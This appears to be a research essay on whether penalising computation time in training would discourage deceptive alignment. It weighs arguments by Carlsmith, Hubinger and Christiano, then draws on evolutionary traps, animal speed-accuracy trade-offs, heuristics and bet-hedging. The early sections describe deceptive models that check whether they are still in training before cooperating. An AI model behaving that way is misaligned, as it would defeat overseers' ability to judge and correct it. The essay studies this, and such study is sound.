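Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network that can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to cooperate takes ten steps, that decision uses 0.1% of the available computation. To estimate the benefit of a simpler goal, he assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the slowdown from deception probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

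This comparison depends on how much weight computation gets relative to parameters, and no measurement supports the weighting Carlsmith implicitly uses. Levin's rule gives the opposite result. Under that rule, 0.1% more running time adds a penalty of log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits, so a deceptive model would be favoured if its description were just one bit shorter. A million parameters can hold far more than one bit. Carlsmith's conclusion holds only if training penalises time much more heavily than Levin's rule does.

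Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". He notes that a model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, and that both effects could be too small to matter compared with other factors, such as when developers stop training.

### The minimal-circuits argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. If part of a program only works out whether to cooperate, a program that skips this reasoning and always cooperates would be faster. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues against the conjecture using circuits, here meaning networks of logic gates without loops. The argument concerns the smallest circuit that solves a task:

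1. For some sets of tasks, such as classifying images from a new collection of labelled examples each time, the smallest circuit contains a learning procedure. It searches for a model that fits the examples and then runs that model.
2. A fast search finds models that are easy to find, and they may not be fast to run. A preference for speed in the whole circuit therefore doesn't guarantee that the model inside it is fast, or honest.
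3. Suppose the search produces a deceptive model on at least one task in the set.
4. Combine the set into a single task that starts by picking one of the original tasks at random. The same circuit is the smallest one for the combined task, so the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive.

Only the fourth step is a mathematical proof. A commenter on the post observed that this proof uses no property of deception and would work for any other behaviour. The case against Christiano's conjecture therefore depends on the first three steps, for which Hubinger gives plausible reasons but no experiments.

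Another commenter questioned the first step, arguing that if speed matters, searching for a model also wastes computation, and it would be faster to build the finished model into the circuit. Hubinger replied that some sets of tasks are too large for this. For example, repeatedly moving downhill is probably a faster way to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function than looking up the answer in an enormous table. The commenter agreed about the table but still expected a combination of good heuristics to be faster than a general search.

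In *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, Carauleanu (2021) suggests that the second step could also fail. Training can adjust the inner learning procedure, so a penalty on total time might push that procedure towards faster models too.

In a comment on Carauleanu's post, Christiano pointed out that the smallest circuit is not the same as the fastest program. A program can store a large table and read only one entry, while a circuit must include gates for the whole table. If a table covers every combination of 30 yes-or-no inputs, a program needs to read only 30 bits and output the answer. A straightforward circuit would contain about a billion gates, though a signal would pass through fewer than a hundred of them in sequence. Penalizing the number of gates therefore discourages large tables, but penalizing a program's steps or a circuit's depth may not.

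### Memorised answers and good heuristics

Hubinger's later post gives an example of a speed preference that harms generalisation. A system predicts how spheres move and collide in a box, and in the training examples, most spheres only hit their neighbours. A general method checks every pair, which takes 499,500 checks for 1,000 spheres. If each sphere has ten neighbours, checking only neighbouring pairs takes 5,000 checks, about 100 times fewer. The faster method works until the spheres mix, and then misses collisions between spheres that started far apart.

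The same problem can affect repeated steps. A general procedure for adding two numbers repeats a step for each digit. If no training example has more than eight digits, a program with exactly eight copies of the step doesn't need to check whether to continue, but it fails on a nine-digit number. In both examples, the input that causes the failure is missing or very rare in training. Hubinger accepts that more varied training data could prevent such failures.

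A fast method can also work on rare inputs. Physics software often regroups objects by their current positions and then checks only those that are close together. This takes far less time than checking every pair, and it would still find the collisions after the spheres in Hubinger's example mix. The faster method in that example fails because its list of neighbours never changes. Training that rewards speed would favour the fixed list if updating it took time and never improved accuracy in training.

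Defenders of a speed preference also argue that slow general reasoning can be a poor choice when time is limited. In the board game Go, there are about 17 billion possible sequences for the first four moves. A player who reasoned from the rules by examining every continuation would run out of time, while one who used heuristics to pick out promising moves could play much better within the same limit. The example shows that heuristics aren't necessarily worse than general reasoning, but it doesn't show how they perform in rare positions.

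The commenter gwern suggested a compromise for chess endgames, the positions with few pieces left. Complete databases of the best moves can take up petabytes, while a program that computes them may need only kilobytes. A system optimized for both time and storage might keep a few megabytes of answers for the most common endgames and compute the rest when needed. Rare endgames would take longer, but the system would still handle them correctly.

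### Whether training charges for time

Ordinary training usually does not directly penalize running time. Any network with a fixed number of layers does the same arithmetic on every input. If a task needs only 60 of 100 layers, planning that fits into the other 40 adds no running time. In such a network, the third premise of the argument against deception fails unless the planning displaces useful computation.

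Developers limit time indirectly when they choose a network's size, because larger networks cost more to train and run. But this only sets a maximum for each input, so the network can still have plenty of spare computation on easy inputs. To discourage hidden planning on those inputs, training would have to penalise the average time used. For example, a network could answer after an earlier layer when possible, or run in repeated rounds with a penalty for each.

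Language models that write out their reasoning use more computation for longer answers, since each additional word requires another run of the network. Some developers use a length penalty, a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer answers. However, the penalty would not apply to planning that a model does without writing more text.

Hubinger also cites experiments on double descent, where error on new data first falls as networks grow, then rises to a peak around the size that just fits the training data, and then falls again. Hubinger argues that choosing the fastest network that fits the data would select one near the peak in error. A commenter objected that the experiments varied the width of the layers, which barely affects speed when a computer computes the units within each layer in parallel. Hubinger acknowledges in the post that penalising depth may do less harm,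 because networks with very different ratios of depth to width can perform about equally well.

Hubinger thinks a bias towards speed would probably improve safety, but might also make models less capable. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of another of his pieces, is more negative. It argues that deceptive models are slower, but that models trained to use less computation would probably perform too poorly to compete. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* warns that many of the arguments lack formal proofs and may not apply directly to neural networks.

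Hubinger, Carauleanu and Carlsmith rely on reasoning, hypothetical cases and rough estimates. None of them trained otherwise identical models with different penalties on computation time and compared how often the models became deceptive. Their work therefore does not test how much extra computation deception takes, how strong the penalty would need to be, or whether fast learning procedures produce deceptive models.

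A time penalty could also make a model less robust on rare inputs. A deceptive model spends time checking whether it is still in training, and a careful model may spend time checking whether an input is one of the rare cases that need a slower method. If those cases never appear in training, both checks add time there without improving accuracy. A penalty strong enough to remove the deceptive model's check could therefore also remove the careful model's.

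## Animal behaviour that works in common conditions and fails in rare ones

Natural selection can leave out a check for the same reason that training can. A male beetle looking for a mate responds to cues, which are features that females usually have, such as colour and size. If every large, shiny brown object in his ancestors' habitat was a female, inspecting objects more closely only wasted time.

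### Beetles and beer bottles

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were in Dongara, Western Australia, where male jewel beetles (*Julodimorpha bakewelli*) were flying a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* reports that some males landed on discarded 375 ml beer bottles and tried to mate with them.

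The two researchers then placed four bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males mounted them in total, according to the passage quoted in KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). No beetle left until the researchers removed it, and one stayed while ants bit his genitals. The bottles had long been dry, so beer was not the attraction. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to reflections from small bumps on it. The beetles are a glossy golden brown.

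The males were strongly attracted to the bottles, but all four bottles were of the same kind, so the observation cannot separate the effect of colour from that of texture. Observing six males also doesn't show how many matings the whole population lost. The known harm is that these males wasted time and ants attacked one of them.

### Mayflies on roads

Smooth water reflects horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction. Many aquatic insects use this light to find water where they can lay their eggs. For most of their history the cue was reliable, because few other large surfaces reflected light in the same way. *Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges* points out that asphalt, solar panels, glass buildings, black plastic sheeting and polished gravestones also do so.

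*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) reports observations and experiments on mayflies at a bridge over the Danube. The lamps attracted huge swarms away from the river, and the dark, smooth road then triggered egg-laying. Eggs laid on such surfaces die. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* reports that artificial surfaces can polarise light even more strongly than a stream does. An insect that prefers the most strongly polarised light may therefore choose the road although the river is nearby.

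Any egg a female lays on the road is lost. The harm to the population depends on how many females reach the bridge before they have laid their eggs in the river.

### How a cue becomes a trap

Biologists call these cases evolutionary traps, a term that Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman introduced in 2002. A trap forms when the environment changes so that a once useful response to a cue now reduces an animal's survival or reproduction. An ecological trap is the narrower case in which the animal chooses a poor habitat when a better one is available.

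Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled traps in populations spread over many connected habitats. The traps did the most harm when they made up a large share of the habitats, were highly attractive to animals and greatly reduced the animals' success in surviving and reproducing.

A strong attraction can make a rare trap important. Suppose that 10% of breeding sites are traps, and that an animal is five times as likely to choose any given trap as any given good site. The share of animals that end up in traps is then

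(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.36.

If animals in traps raise no young, the population loses about 36% of its reproduction, whereas it would lose 10% if the animals settled at random. The circuit search in Impagliazzo's Heuristica likewise leads to unusual inputs.

Speed may contribute to some traps. Migratory birds often have little time to choose a breeding site, and *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* explains that they judge it by indirect cues such as vegetation, which let them assess it quickly. But this does not show that time pressure causes the mistakes. Birds with more time might use the same cues, since they cannot tell in spring how much food there will be in summer, however long they inspect the site.

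### New conditions and rare conditions

Most documented traps involve new conditions rather than rare ones. A beer bottle was an out-of-distribution input for a beetle whose ancestors evolved without glass. *Evolution of the polycrisis* gives further examples, including seabirds that cannot distinguish plastic from plankton and island animals that do not recognise introduced predators as a threat. Selection had no such failures to act on until people brought the plastic and the predators.

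Selection has often had too little time since then. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that evolution is often unlikely to keep pace with changes made by people, so learning may matter more. Animals cannot learn to avoid some traps because they make the choice only once. A mayfly that has laid all her eggs on a road cannot try again, the way a bird can try a new place the year after failing to raise young.

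Traps are therefore good evidence that a useful cue can fail after the environment changes. They are much weaker evidence about rare conditions that recur over many generations, such as severe droughts. Selection can favour checking for those conditions, depending on how much occasional disasters affect fitness relative to the everyday benefit of skipping the check.

The published cases also cannot show how often simple cues fail. Researchers usually start with a striking failure, such as a road covered in dead mayflies, and then look for the cue behind it. They have little reason to report an animal that ignores a new object. To estimate the failure rate, they would have to choose a set of cues without knowing the outcomes, then count how many became misleading after a change.

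### Fast and slow decisions by bumblebees

Laboratory experiments on animal decisions come closer to testing speed pressure, because researchers can change the penalty for an error while keeping the task the same. In a 2003 study by Lars Chittka and colleagues, bumblebees chose between "virtual flowers" of two very similar colours, projected onto the wall of a flight arena. One colour gave sugar solution and the other plain water. *Visual Search and Decision Making in Bees* (Skorupski, Spaethe and Chittka, 2006) reports that among ten bees, those that took longer to choose made fewer mistakes.

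The researchers then replaced the water with bitter quinine, which made errors more unpleasant. All ten bees became more accurate. Nine took longer to choose, but only five took much longer, and four improved with little extra time. The bees could already see well enough to choose more accurately with water, but hadn't because errors had little consequence.

The extra time is not always necessary. In *Long Term Effects of Aversive Reinforcement on Colour Discrimination Learning*, bumblebees inspected flowers for about as long before landing whether the wrong flowers held water or quinine. Individual bees did have consistent habits, and those that decided quickly at trial 14 were still quick at trial 29.

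When the colours are easy to tell apart, slower bees are no more accurate than fast ones. *Speed–accuracy tradeoffs in animal decision making* (Chittka, Skorupski and Raine, 2009), a review, draws the same distinction between easy and hard tasks for animal decisions in general. Accuracy on an easy task is high at any realistic speed, so taking longer doesn't improve it.

Faster decisions are sometimes more accurate. In *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023) trained 20 honeybees over 18 trials with colours that brought sugar or quinine at different rates. In a test with the colour that had always brought sugar and the one that had always brought quinine, the bees landed on the sugar colour sooner than on the quinine colour. In a test with two ambiguous blends of these colours, accuracy fell and the difference in time disappeared.

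MaBouDi and colleagues suggest that a bee demands strong evidence for a quick landing and accepts weaker evidence as time passes. On this account, quick landings tend to be correct because the evidence was clear, while late ones include more guesses. Hurrying the bees would not necessarily make them more accurate. Difficulty affects both time and accuracy, so a simple comparison of fast and slow decisions can misrepresent the effect of speed pressure.

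### Urgent decisions by ant colonies

House-hunting ants provide a more direct test. In *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making*, Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2003) gave colonies of *Leptothorax albipennis* a choice of new nests in either harsh or benign conditions. In harsh conditions the colonies chose sooner and discriminated less between good and poor nests. They had found all the alternatives before they began to move, so their mistakes came from misjudging the nests, not from overlooking a better one.

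Chittka and colleagues describe how ant scouts that like a new nest site recruit other ants to inspect it. When enough ants have gathered there, the scouts begin carrying the rest of the colony to the site. The number required, called a quorum, is lower when the old nest has been destroyed or conditions are harsh. A low quorum saves time but lets a few mistaken scouts move the whole colony to a poor site.

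Of the studies in this section, the ant experiment supports the strong claim most directly, because the researchers changed the urgency and colonies made worse choices. However, it tested how well colonies judged nests in general, not whether urgency did more damage in rare cases than in common ones. *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* reports that colonies could also weaken the trade-off, improving both speed and accuracy, by gathering information before they started deciding. Most earlier studies had assumed that ants start gathering it only when they start deciding.

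### Rare mistakes that are worth making

In the bee experiments, similar colours made the task hard, but both colours appeared often. Orchids that offer no nectar are a better example of a rare input. Some resemble rewarding flowers only superficially, yet bees still visit them. Chittka and colleagues suggest that where these orchids are rare, inspecting every flower closely enough to avoid them may take a bee more time than the wasted visits do, but they say this still needs testing.

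Suppose a bee takes 0.2 seconds to look closely at a flower, a visit to an empty orchid wastes 5 seconds, and one flower in 100 is an orchid. Over 100 flowers, looking closely takes 20 seconds and saves 5. A bee that skips the closer look makes an avoidable mistake on the rare orchid but collects more food per hour. Looking closely becomes worthwhile once more than 4 flowers in 100 are orchids.

The balance between speed and caution is different when a mistake can be fatal. Some crab spiders match the colour of the flower on which they wait for prey. Bees that have met these spiders fly more slowly afterwards and scan flowers for nearly twice as long as they need to detect a conspicuous spider. This check for a rare danger slows them down at every flower, including the safe ones. But they add it after surviving an encounter, and a bee's first attack may kill it.

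Fast, error-prone foraging may also benefit bumblebees when the available flowers change. Bees that make more mistakes can discover a new, more profitable kind of flower sooner than accurate bees do.

### Why ignoring information can help

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues dispute the assumption that saving effort with a simple rule must reduce accuracy. They study fast-and-frugal heuristics, which use few pieces of information. Their best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two options scores higher on some measure.

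The rule needs a ranking of the cues by validity. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* gives the formula

V = R / (R + W),

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong decisions that the cue produces in cases where the two options differ on it. A cue that is right in 40 such cases and wrong in 10 has a validity of 0.8. Take-the-best then works as follows:

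1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If the options differ on it, choose the one that the cue favours and stop.
3. If they do not differ, look at the next cue.
4. If no cue separates the options, guess.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* illustrates two simple heuristics, take-the-best and tallying, with a football match between Germany and England. Suppose the cues, from most to least valid, are league position, the result of the last match, playing at home and recent goals. If the teams are level in the league and Germany won the last match, take-the-best predicts a German win and ignores the remaining cues. Tallying counts the cues that favour each team. If England is at home and has scored more goals recently, tallying predicts an English win because two cues favour England and only one favours Germany.

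In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these rules with multiple regression, a standard method that calculates a weight for every cue. They fitted each method to half of the objects in each of 20 real data sets and tested it on the other half. A rule called minimalist works like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order.

| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the fitted half | Correct on the new half |
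|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate on the data used to fit it, but take-the-best did better on new objects with less than a third of the cues, which is a less-is-more effect. Minimalist used the fewest cues and did worst, so using few cues was not enough to produce the effect. Take-the-best also has to rank the cues in advance, so each decision takes little work but the learning does not.

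### Bias and variance

The usual explanation divides a method's expected squared error on new cases into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the method's predictions over many possible training samples. Variance measures how much those predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A simple rule may have high bias because it cannot represent the true pattern, but low variance because it estimates little from the data.

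If the true pattern is linear, a regression with eight independent, normally distributed cues has no bias. With a noise variance of 1 and n training examples, its variance on new cases is 8/(n − 9). A rule with weights fixed in advance has no variance, and in this example its squared bias is 0.25. With 20 examples, the expected error, including noise, is about 1.73 for the regression and 1.25 for the fixed rule. The two errors are equal at 41 examples. With 100, the regression's error falls to about 1.09, while the fixed rule's stays at 1.25.

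If the noise variance is 4 instead of 1, the regression needs 137 examples to match the fixed rule. This agrees with *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, which lists conditions where simple heuristics can do better. These are when evidence is scarce relative to the number of cues, outcomes are hard to predict, or cues are redundant. Redundancy helps because ignoring a cue that mostly repeats another introduces little bias.

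### When the advantage holds

Critics accept that simple rules can beat ordinary regression but dispute the reason. Ordinary regression is easy to beat on small samples because it does nothing to limit its variance. *Robust priors for regularized regression* describes a compromise that fits a heuristic to the data, then penalises a regression for moving away from the heuristic's weights. The result ranges from ordinary regression, when there is no penalty, to complete agreement with the heuristic when the penalty is very large.

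*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* places take-the-best and tallying at one end of a range of methods. In its simulations, methods between the two ends performed best, so giving some information less weight was better than ignoring it. On this account, the heuristics succeed because their assumptions roughly fit the environment, and saving computation is a separate benefit.

*Cognitive success* explains that no method of prediction is best in every environment. Gigerenzer's group makes a similar point with the term "ecological rationality", which means that a heuristic is good only relative to the environment where someone uses it. The disagreement is partly about how a person or animal could know which environment they are in.

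In the 1999 comparison, the new objects came from the same data sets as the objects used for fitting. The results therefore show that a simple rule can generalise well to new cases of a familiar kind, but not that it will still work when the meaning of the cues changes. If the first cue in take-the-best has a validity of 0.9 and a change in the environment reverses its meaning, the rule is wrong in 90% of the cases where the options differ on that cue, and it uses no other cue that could correct the error. Tallying can still be right if enough of the remaining cues favour the correct option. Redundant cues are safe to ignore while the environment is stable, but they become useful when the best cue fails. If female jewel beetles have a distinctive scent, a male that also checked for it might have left the bottles alone, but it would have spent more time on every real female.

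## How natural selection weighs speed against rare events

Whether selection keeps a precaution, such as a male beetle's closer look at a possible mate, depends on how its daily disadvantage and rare benefit combine over many generations. Growth factors multiply across seasons, so a population that doubles in one season and shrinks to a tenth in the next ends at a fifth of its original size, even though the average of the two factors, 2 and 0.1, is above 1.

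Biologists measure a lineage's long-run growth by the geometric mean, which they calculate by multiplying the growth factors of n seasons and taking the nth root. Ordinary training instead minimises the arithmetic mean of the errors, so small gains on common examples can make up for a severe failure on a rare one.

### One bad season in 20

Suppose one season in 20 is bad. A fast type of animal breeds quickly but has no defence against bad seasons, while a careful type spends some of its resources on such a defence.

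| | Fast type | Careful type |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor in a good season | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Growth factor in a bad season | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.145 | 1.085 |
| Geometric mean | 1.060 | 1.083 |
| Size after 20 seasons, starting from 1 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

The fast type has the higher arithmetic mean, but after 100 seasons the careful type is about eight times as numerous. Most of the fast type's average comes from lucky histories. If each season independently has a 1-in-20 chance of being bad, the fast lineage's average size after 20 seasons is 15. Histories with no bad season contribute about 92% of that average, but they occur only 36% of the time.

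The result depends on how often bad seasons occur. If their frequency is p, the fast type does better in the long run when

(1 − p) × ln(1.2/1.1) > p × ln(0.8/0.1),

which means when fewer than about one season in 25 is bad. By the arithmetic mean, it does better up to one bad season in 8. Selection can therefore also favour the fragile type if disasters are rare enough and some individuals survive them. If a bad season killed every fast individual, the fast type's geometric mean would be zero at any frequency.

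The geometric mean matters here because a bad season affects the whole lineage at once. If a different twentieth of the fast individuals met the hazard each season, the lineage would grow steadily by a factor of 1.145. A bee's wasted visits to empty orchids are closer to the second case because they average out over many flowers.

### Seeds that wait

In 1966, the ecologist Dan Cohen used this reasoning to explain why many desert plants leave some of their seeds dormant in the soil, even in years with good rain. This is bet-hedging, which means accepting lower average success so that success varies less over time.

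Suppose that 60% of years are good. A seed that germinates produces 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a seed that waits has a 90% chance of surviving to the next year. If a share g of the seeds germinates, the growth factor is 0.9(1 − g) + 10g in a good year and 0.9(1 − g) in a bad one. If every seed germinates, the arithmetic mean of the growth factor is highest, at 6, but the first bad year kills the whole lineage. Long-run growth is highest when about 56% of the seeds germinate. The arithmetic mean is then only 3.8, but the geometric mean is about 2, so the lineage roughly doubles each year on average.

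Lawrence Venable tested the theory in 2007 with long-term records of annual plants in the Sonoran Desert. In species whose reproductive success varied more from year to year, a smaller share of seeds germinated, as the theory predicts. The species may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

Some bacteria also wait out bad conditions as spores. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, estimate that making a spore takes 8 to 10 hours, while an ordinary cell division takes 30 to 60 minutes. After about two hours the cell can no longer reverse the process, and by then it has used 85% of the energy needed to read the necessary genes and build the proteins. If food returns soon afterwards, the cell has fallen behind its neighbours without benefiting from the spore.

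In published laboratory cultures, a median of roughly 30% of cells formed spores, and the share ranged from none to all. Some biologists interpret partial spore formation as bet-hedging, but Karakoç and colleagues note that differences in strains, food and temperature probably explain part of the variation.

### Why rarely used defences disappear

A defence that is beneficial on average can still disappear between the occasions when it is useful. For example, a defence that raises survival by 10% in one generation out of 10,000 has an average benefit of 0.1/10,000, or 0.00001 per generation. Mutation disables the defence in a small share of offspring. If that share is larger than the average benefit, broken copies appear faster than selection removes them, and the defence decays.

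Complex defences are especially vulnerable because damage to any one of many genes can disable them. In *Mutations Leading to Loss of Sporulation Ability in Bacillus subtilis*, Masel and Maughan (2007) studied a spore-forming population with an unusually high mutation rate and found that mutations impaired spore formation at a rate of 0.003. At that rate, a defence with a 10% benefit would need to be useful about once every 33 generations to persist.

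This rule of thumb does not work for disasters that kill every individual without the defence. Joanna Masel and colleagues modelled those in *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007). The main question in their model is whether the defence will last until the next disaster. In a constant environment, the expected time until a population loses it depends mainly on

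1 / (m + s/2),

where m is the rate at which mutation disables the defence and s is the advantage of individuals that lack it. If the expected time is more than 18 times the average interval between disasters, a sufficiently large population keeps the defence for at least 100 million generations on average.

In this model, a small growth advantage s for individuals without the defence makes a population far more vulnerable to rare disasters, as the strong claim predicts. Suppose m is one in a million. If those individuals have no advantage, the expression gives a million generations, and disasters about 56,000 generations apart are frequent enough to preserve the defence. If they grow 0.1% faster, the expression gives about 2,000 generations, and disasters have to come about every 110 generations. These figures are rough and leave out a weak dependence on population size.

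Selection can also fail to favor a trait with long-term benefits because it acts only on differences between individuals within a generation. *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues, 2019) examines plasticity, an organism's ability to adjust to its environment. If the environment changes more slowly than generations turn over, individuals gain nothing from plasticity during their lives, even when it would help their descendants. Preparation for change evolves more easily when changes are more frequent. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* reports experiments in which populations became best at producing useful mutants when the environment switched between two states about every 30 generations.

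### Unused abilities in Lenski's bacteria

In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid, where glucose is the only food that nearly all of the populations can use. The bacteria finish it within a few hours, so those that grow fast get most of it. They have little use for other sugars and are never exposed to antibiotics, so the experiment is a good test of what happens to abilities that no longer matter.

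Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, describes two ways a population can lose such an ability. In a trade-off, a mutation that improves growth on glucose also damages the other ability. In mutational decay, the damaging mutations don't affect growth on glucose, so selection does not remove them. Trade-offs should cause early losses that many populations share, because adaptation is fastest at the start. Decay should be slow, and worse in populations with high mutation rates. Six of the 12 populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original, so researchers can compare them with the other six.

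Early tests of respiration suggested that the bacteria had quickly become worse at using many other foods. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found that these tests also showed a decline on glucose, which the bacteria had clearly become better at using. They measured growth directly instead. After 20,000 generations, the evolved strains grew faster than the ancestor in 165 combinations of strain and food, and slower in 99. By 50,000 generations, they grew faster in 119 combinations and slower in 167.

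Most of the damage was in strains with high mutation rates. Five of the seven had become worse on almost every alternative food, while the other strains still had more gains than losses (80 against 52). Cooling the cultures from 37°C to 30°C restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where a high-mutation strain had lost it, which fits an accumulation of mutations that make proteins less stable. So for most foods, pressure to grow quickly on glucose was not the main cause of the loss. Ribose and maltose were exceptions. Every population lost the ability to use ribose early on, and growth on maltose also tended to decline.

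Antibiotic resistance followed a different pattern. In *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues (2019) tested strains from all 12 populations against 15 drugs. Resistance was lower than the ancestor's in 201 of 360 tests and higher in 45. On average, it fell by almost half in the first 2,000 generations, but only by about another quarter in the next 48,000. *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* also reports that all four later strains it examined had become more sensitive to ampicillin, ceftriaxone and tetracycline.

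Populations with high mutation rates had not lost significantly more resistance than the others, although comparing six populations with six could miss a modest difference. Lamrabet and colleagues conclude that the loss came mostly from side effects of beneficial mutations. This is closer to the strong claim, because adapting to everyday conditions weakened a defence. But all 12 populations lived under the same conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether weaker pressure for fast growth would have preserved more resistance.

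A trade-off can also disappear. The ancestral strain carried a mutation that made it resistant to streptomycin, and none of the evolved strains lost any resistance. The mutation probably reduced fitness when it first arose, but a second mutation seems to have removed that disadvantage before the experiment began.

Experiments on *Bacillus subtilis* suggest that both mutation accumulation and selection can cause the loss of spore formation. *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation* (Maughan, Masel and colleagues, 2007) found that mutation alone was enough to explain the loss in four of five populations. A later study by Maughan, Birky and Nicholson found no large deletions after 6,000 generations, so smaller mutations must have caused the loss. But when Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues renewed the food often in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie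 the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis* (2025), spore production fell by the fourth transfer to fresh food, and separate cultures changed in similar ways. Such rapid, repeated change is more typical of selection, as *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* explains for microbes that evolve to live inside other cells.

### Speed and accuracy in molecules

A ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, has to pick the right building block from many similar molecules. The right one binds more firmly, so wrong ones tend to fall off sooner. Waiting longer before accepting a molecule improves accuracy, but the right one also falls off more often.

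Suppose that right and wrong molecules are equally common, and that wrong ones leave 100 times as fast. Let f be the rate at which the ribosome accepts a bound molecule, divided by the rate at which right ones leave. A right molecule then has a chance f/(f + 1) of acceptance and a wrong one f/(f + 100). The number of wrong acceptances for each right one is

(f + 1) / (f + 100).

| Method | Wrong acceptances | Right molecules accepted |
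|---|---|---|
| One fast check (f = 10) | 1 per 10 right ones | 91% |
| One slow check (f = 0.1) | 1 per 91 right ones | 9% |
| Two fast checks (f = 10 in each) | 1 per 100 right ones | 83% |

In 1974, the physicist John Hopfield proposed that cells use repeated checks of this kind, which he called kinetic proofreading. The cell has to use energy between the checks to make the step practically irreversible. Otherwise, molecules could reach the later stage by a route that avoids the first check. This use of energy lets a cell be much more accurate without a very slow check. Proofreading seems to take little energy when cells copy DNA. Karakoç and colleagues leave it out of their energy estimate because proofreading and joining the new DNA fragments add, in total, less than 0.01% to the energy used directly in copying.

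Real enzymes seem to be tuned more for speed than for accuracy. In 2017, Kinshuk Banerjee, Anatoly Kolomeisky and Oleg Igoshin put measured reaction rates for the *E. coli* ribosome and a viral enzyme that copies DNA into a model of proofreading. Both were closer to their highest possible speed than to their highest possible accuracy. Some streptomycin-resistant bacteria have ribosomes that are more accurate than normal, but they make proteins and grow more slowly. This is good evidence that selection favours speed even when it leads to some errors. However, these errors are mostly random slips on ordinary inputs, so they are not evidence that speed does extra damage on rare ones.

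### Spare capacity in bones and organs

Bones and organs are usually stronger or larger than an animal needs on an ordinary day. Their safety factor is their capacity divided by the greatest load they normally have to bear. The zoologist R. McNeill Alexander argued in 1981 that selection should balance the burden of a stronger structure against the risk and harm of failure.

For example, suppose that each unit of safety factor costs an animal 1% of its expected offspring, and that a broken bone costs it all of them. If the risk of a break is 10^(−k) at safety factor k, the total cost is

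0.01k + 10^(−k).

This is lowest at a safety factor of about 2.4, where one animal in 230 still breaks a bone. Preventing more breaks would lose more offspring than it saved. The arithmetic mean is appropriate here because different animals break bones at different times.

In a 2002 review, Jared Diamond found that most biological safety factors lie between 1.2 and 10, similar to the range for engineered structures. They tend to be larger where loads vary more or failure does more harm, and smaller where extra capacity takes more resources. Selection can therefore preserve extra capacity for rare loads despite the resources it uses, provided those loads have occurred often enough in the past.

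In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle introduced highly optimised tolerance, the idea that a system designed to use limited resources efficiently becomes robust to expected hazards but fragile to unexpected ones. One of their models is a forest in which sparks are more common in some places than in others. An optimised forest has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few elsewhere, so it loses few trees in most fires but many when a spark lands in an unusual place.

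Suppose that 99% of hazards are of a common type and 1% are of a rare type, and that a designer has one unit of protection to divide between the two types. Each hazard causes a loss of 1/r, where r is the share of protection given to its type. The average loss is lowest when each type's share is proportional to the square root of its frequency.

| Protection against common and rare hazards | Loss from a common hazard | Loss from a rare hazard | Average loss |
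|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (50% and 50%) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Optimised for the average (91% and 9%) | 1.1 | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| More cautious (75% and 25%) | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

Optimising for the average lowers the usual loss but makes the rare one more than five times as large. If the rare hazard later makes up half of all cases, the average loss rises from 1.2 to 6.0, while the equal division still gives 2.0. The cautious division avoids most of the rare loss and raises the average loss only slightly. Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer found a similar effect in the forest model in 2002. Adding risk aversion to the design objective made disastrously large fires much less likely. The fragility therefore comes from the objective as well as from the limit on resources.

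### How far the comparison with training holds

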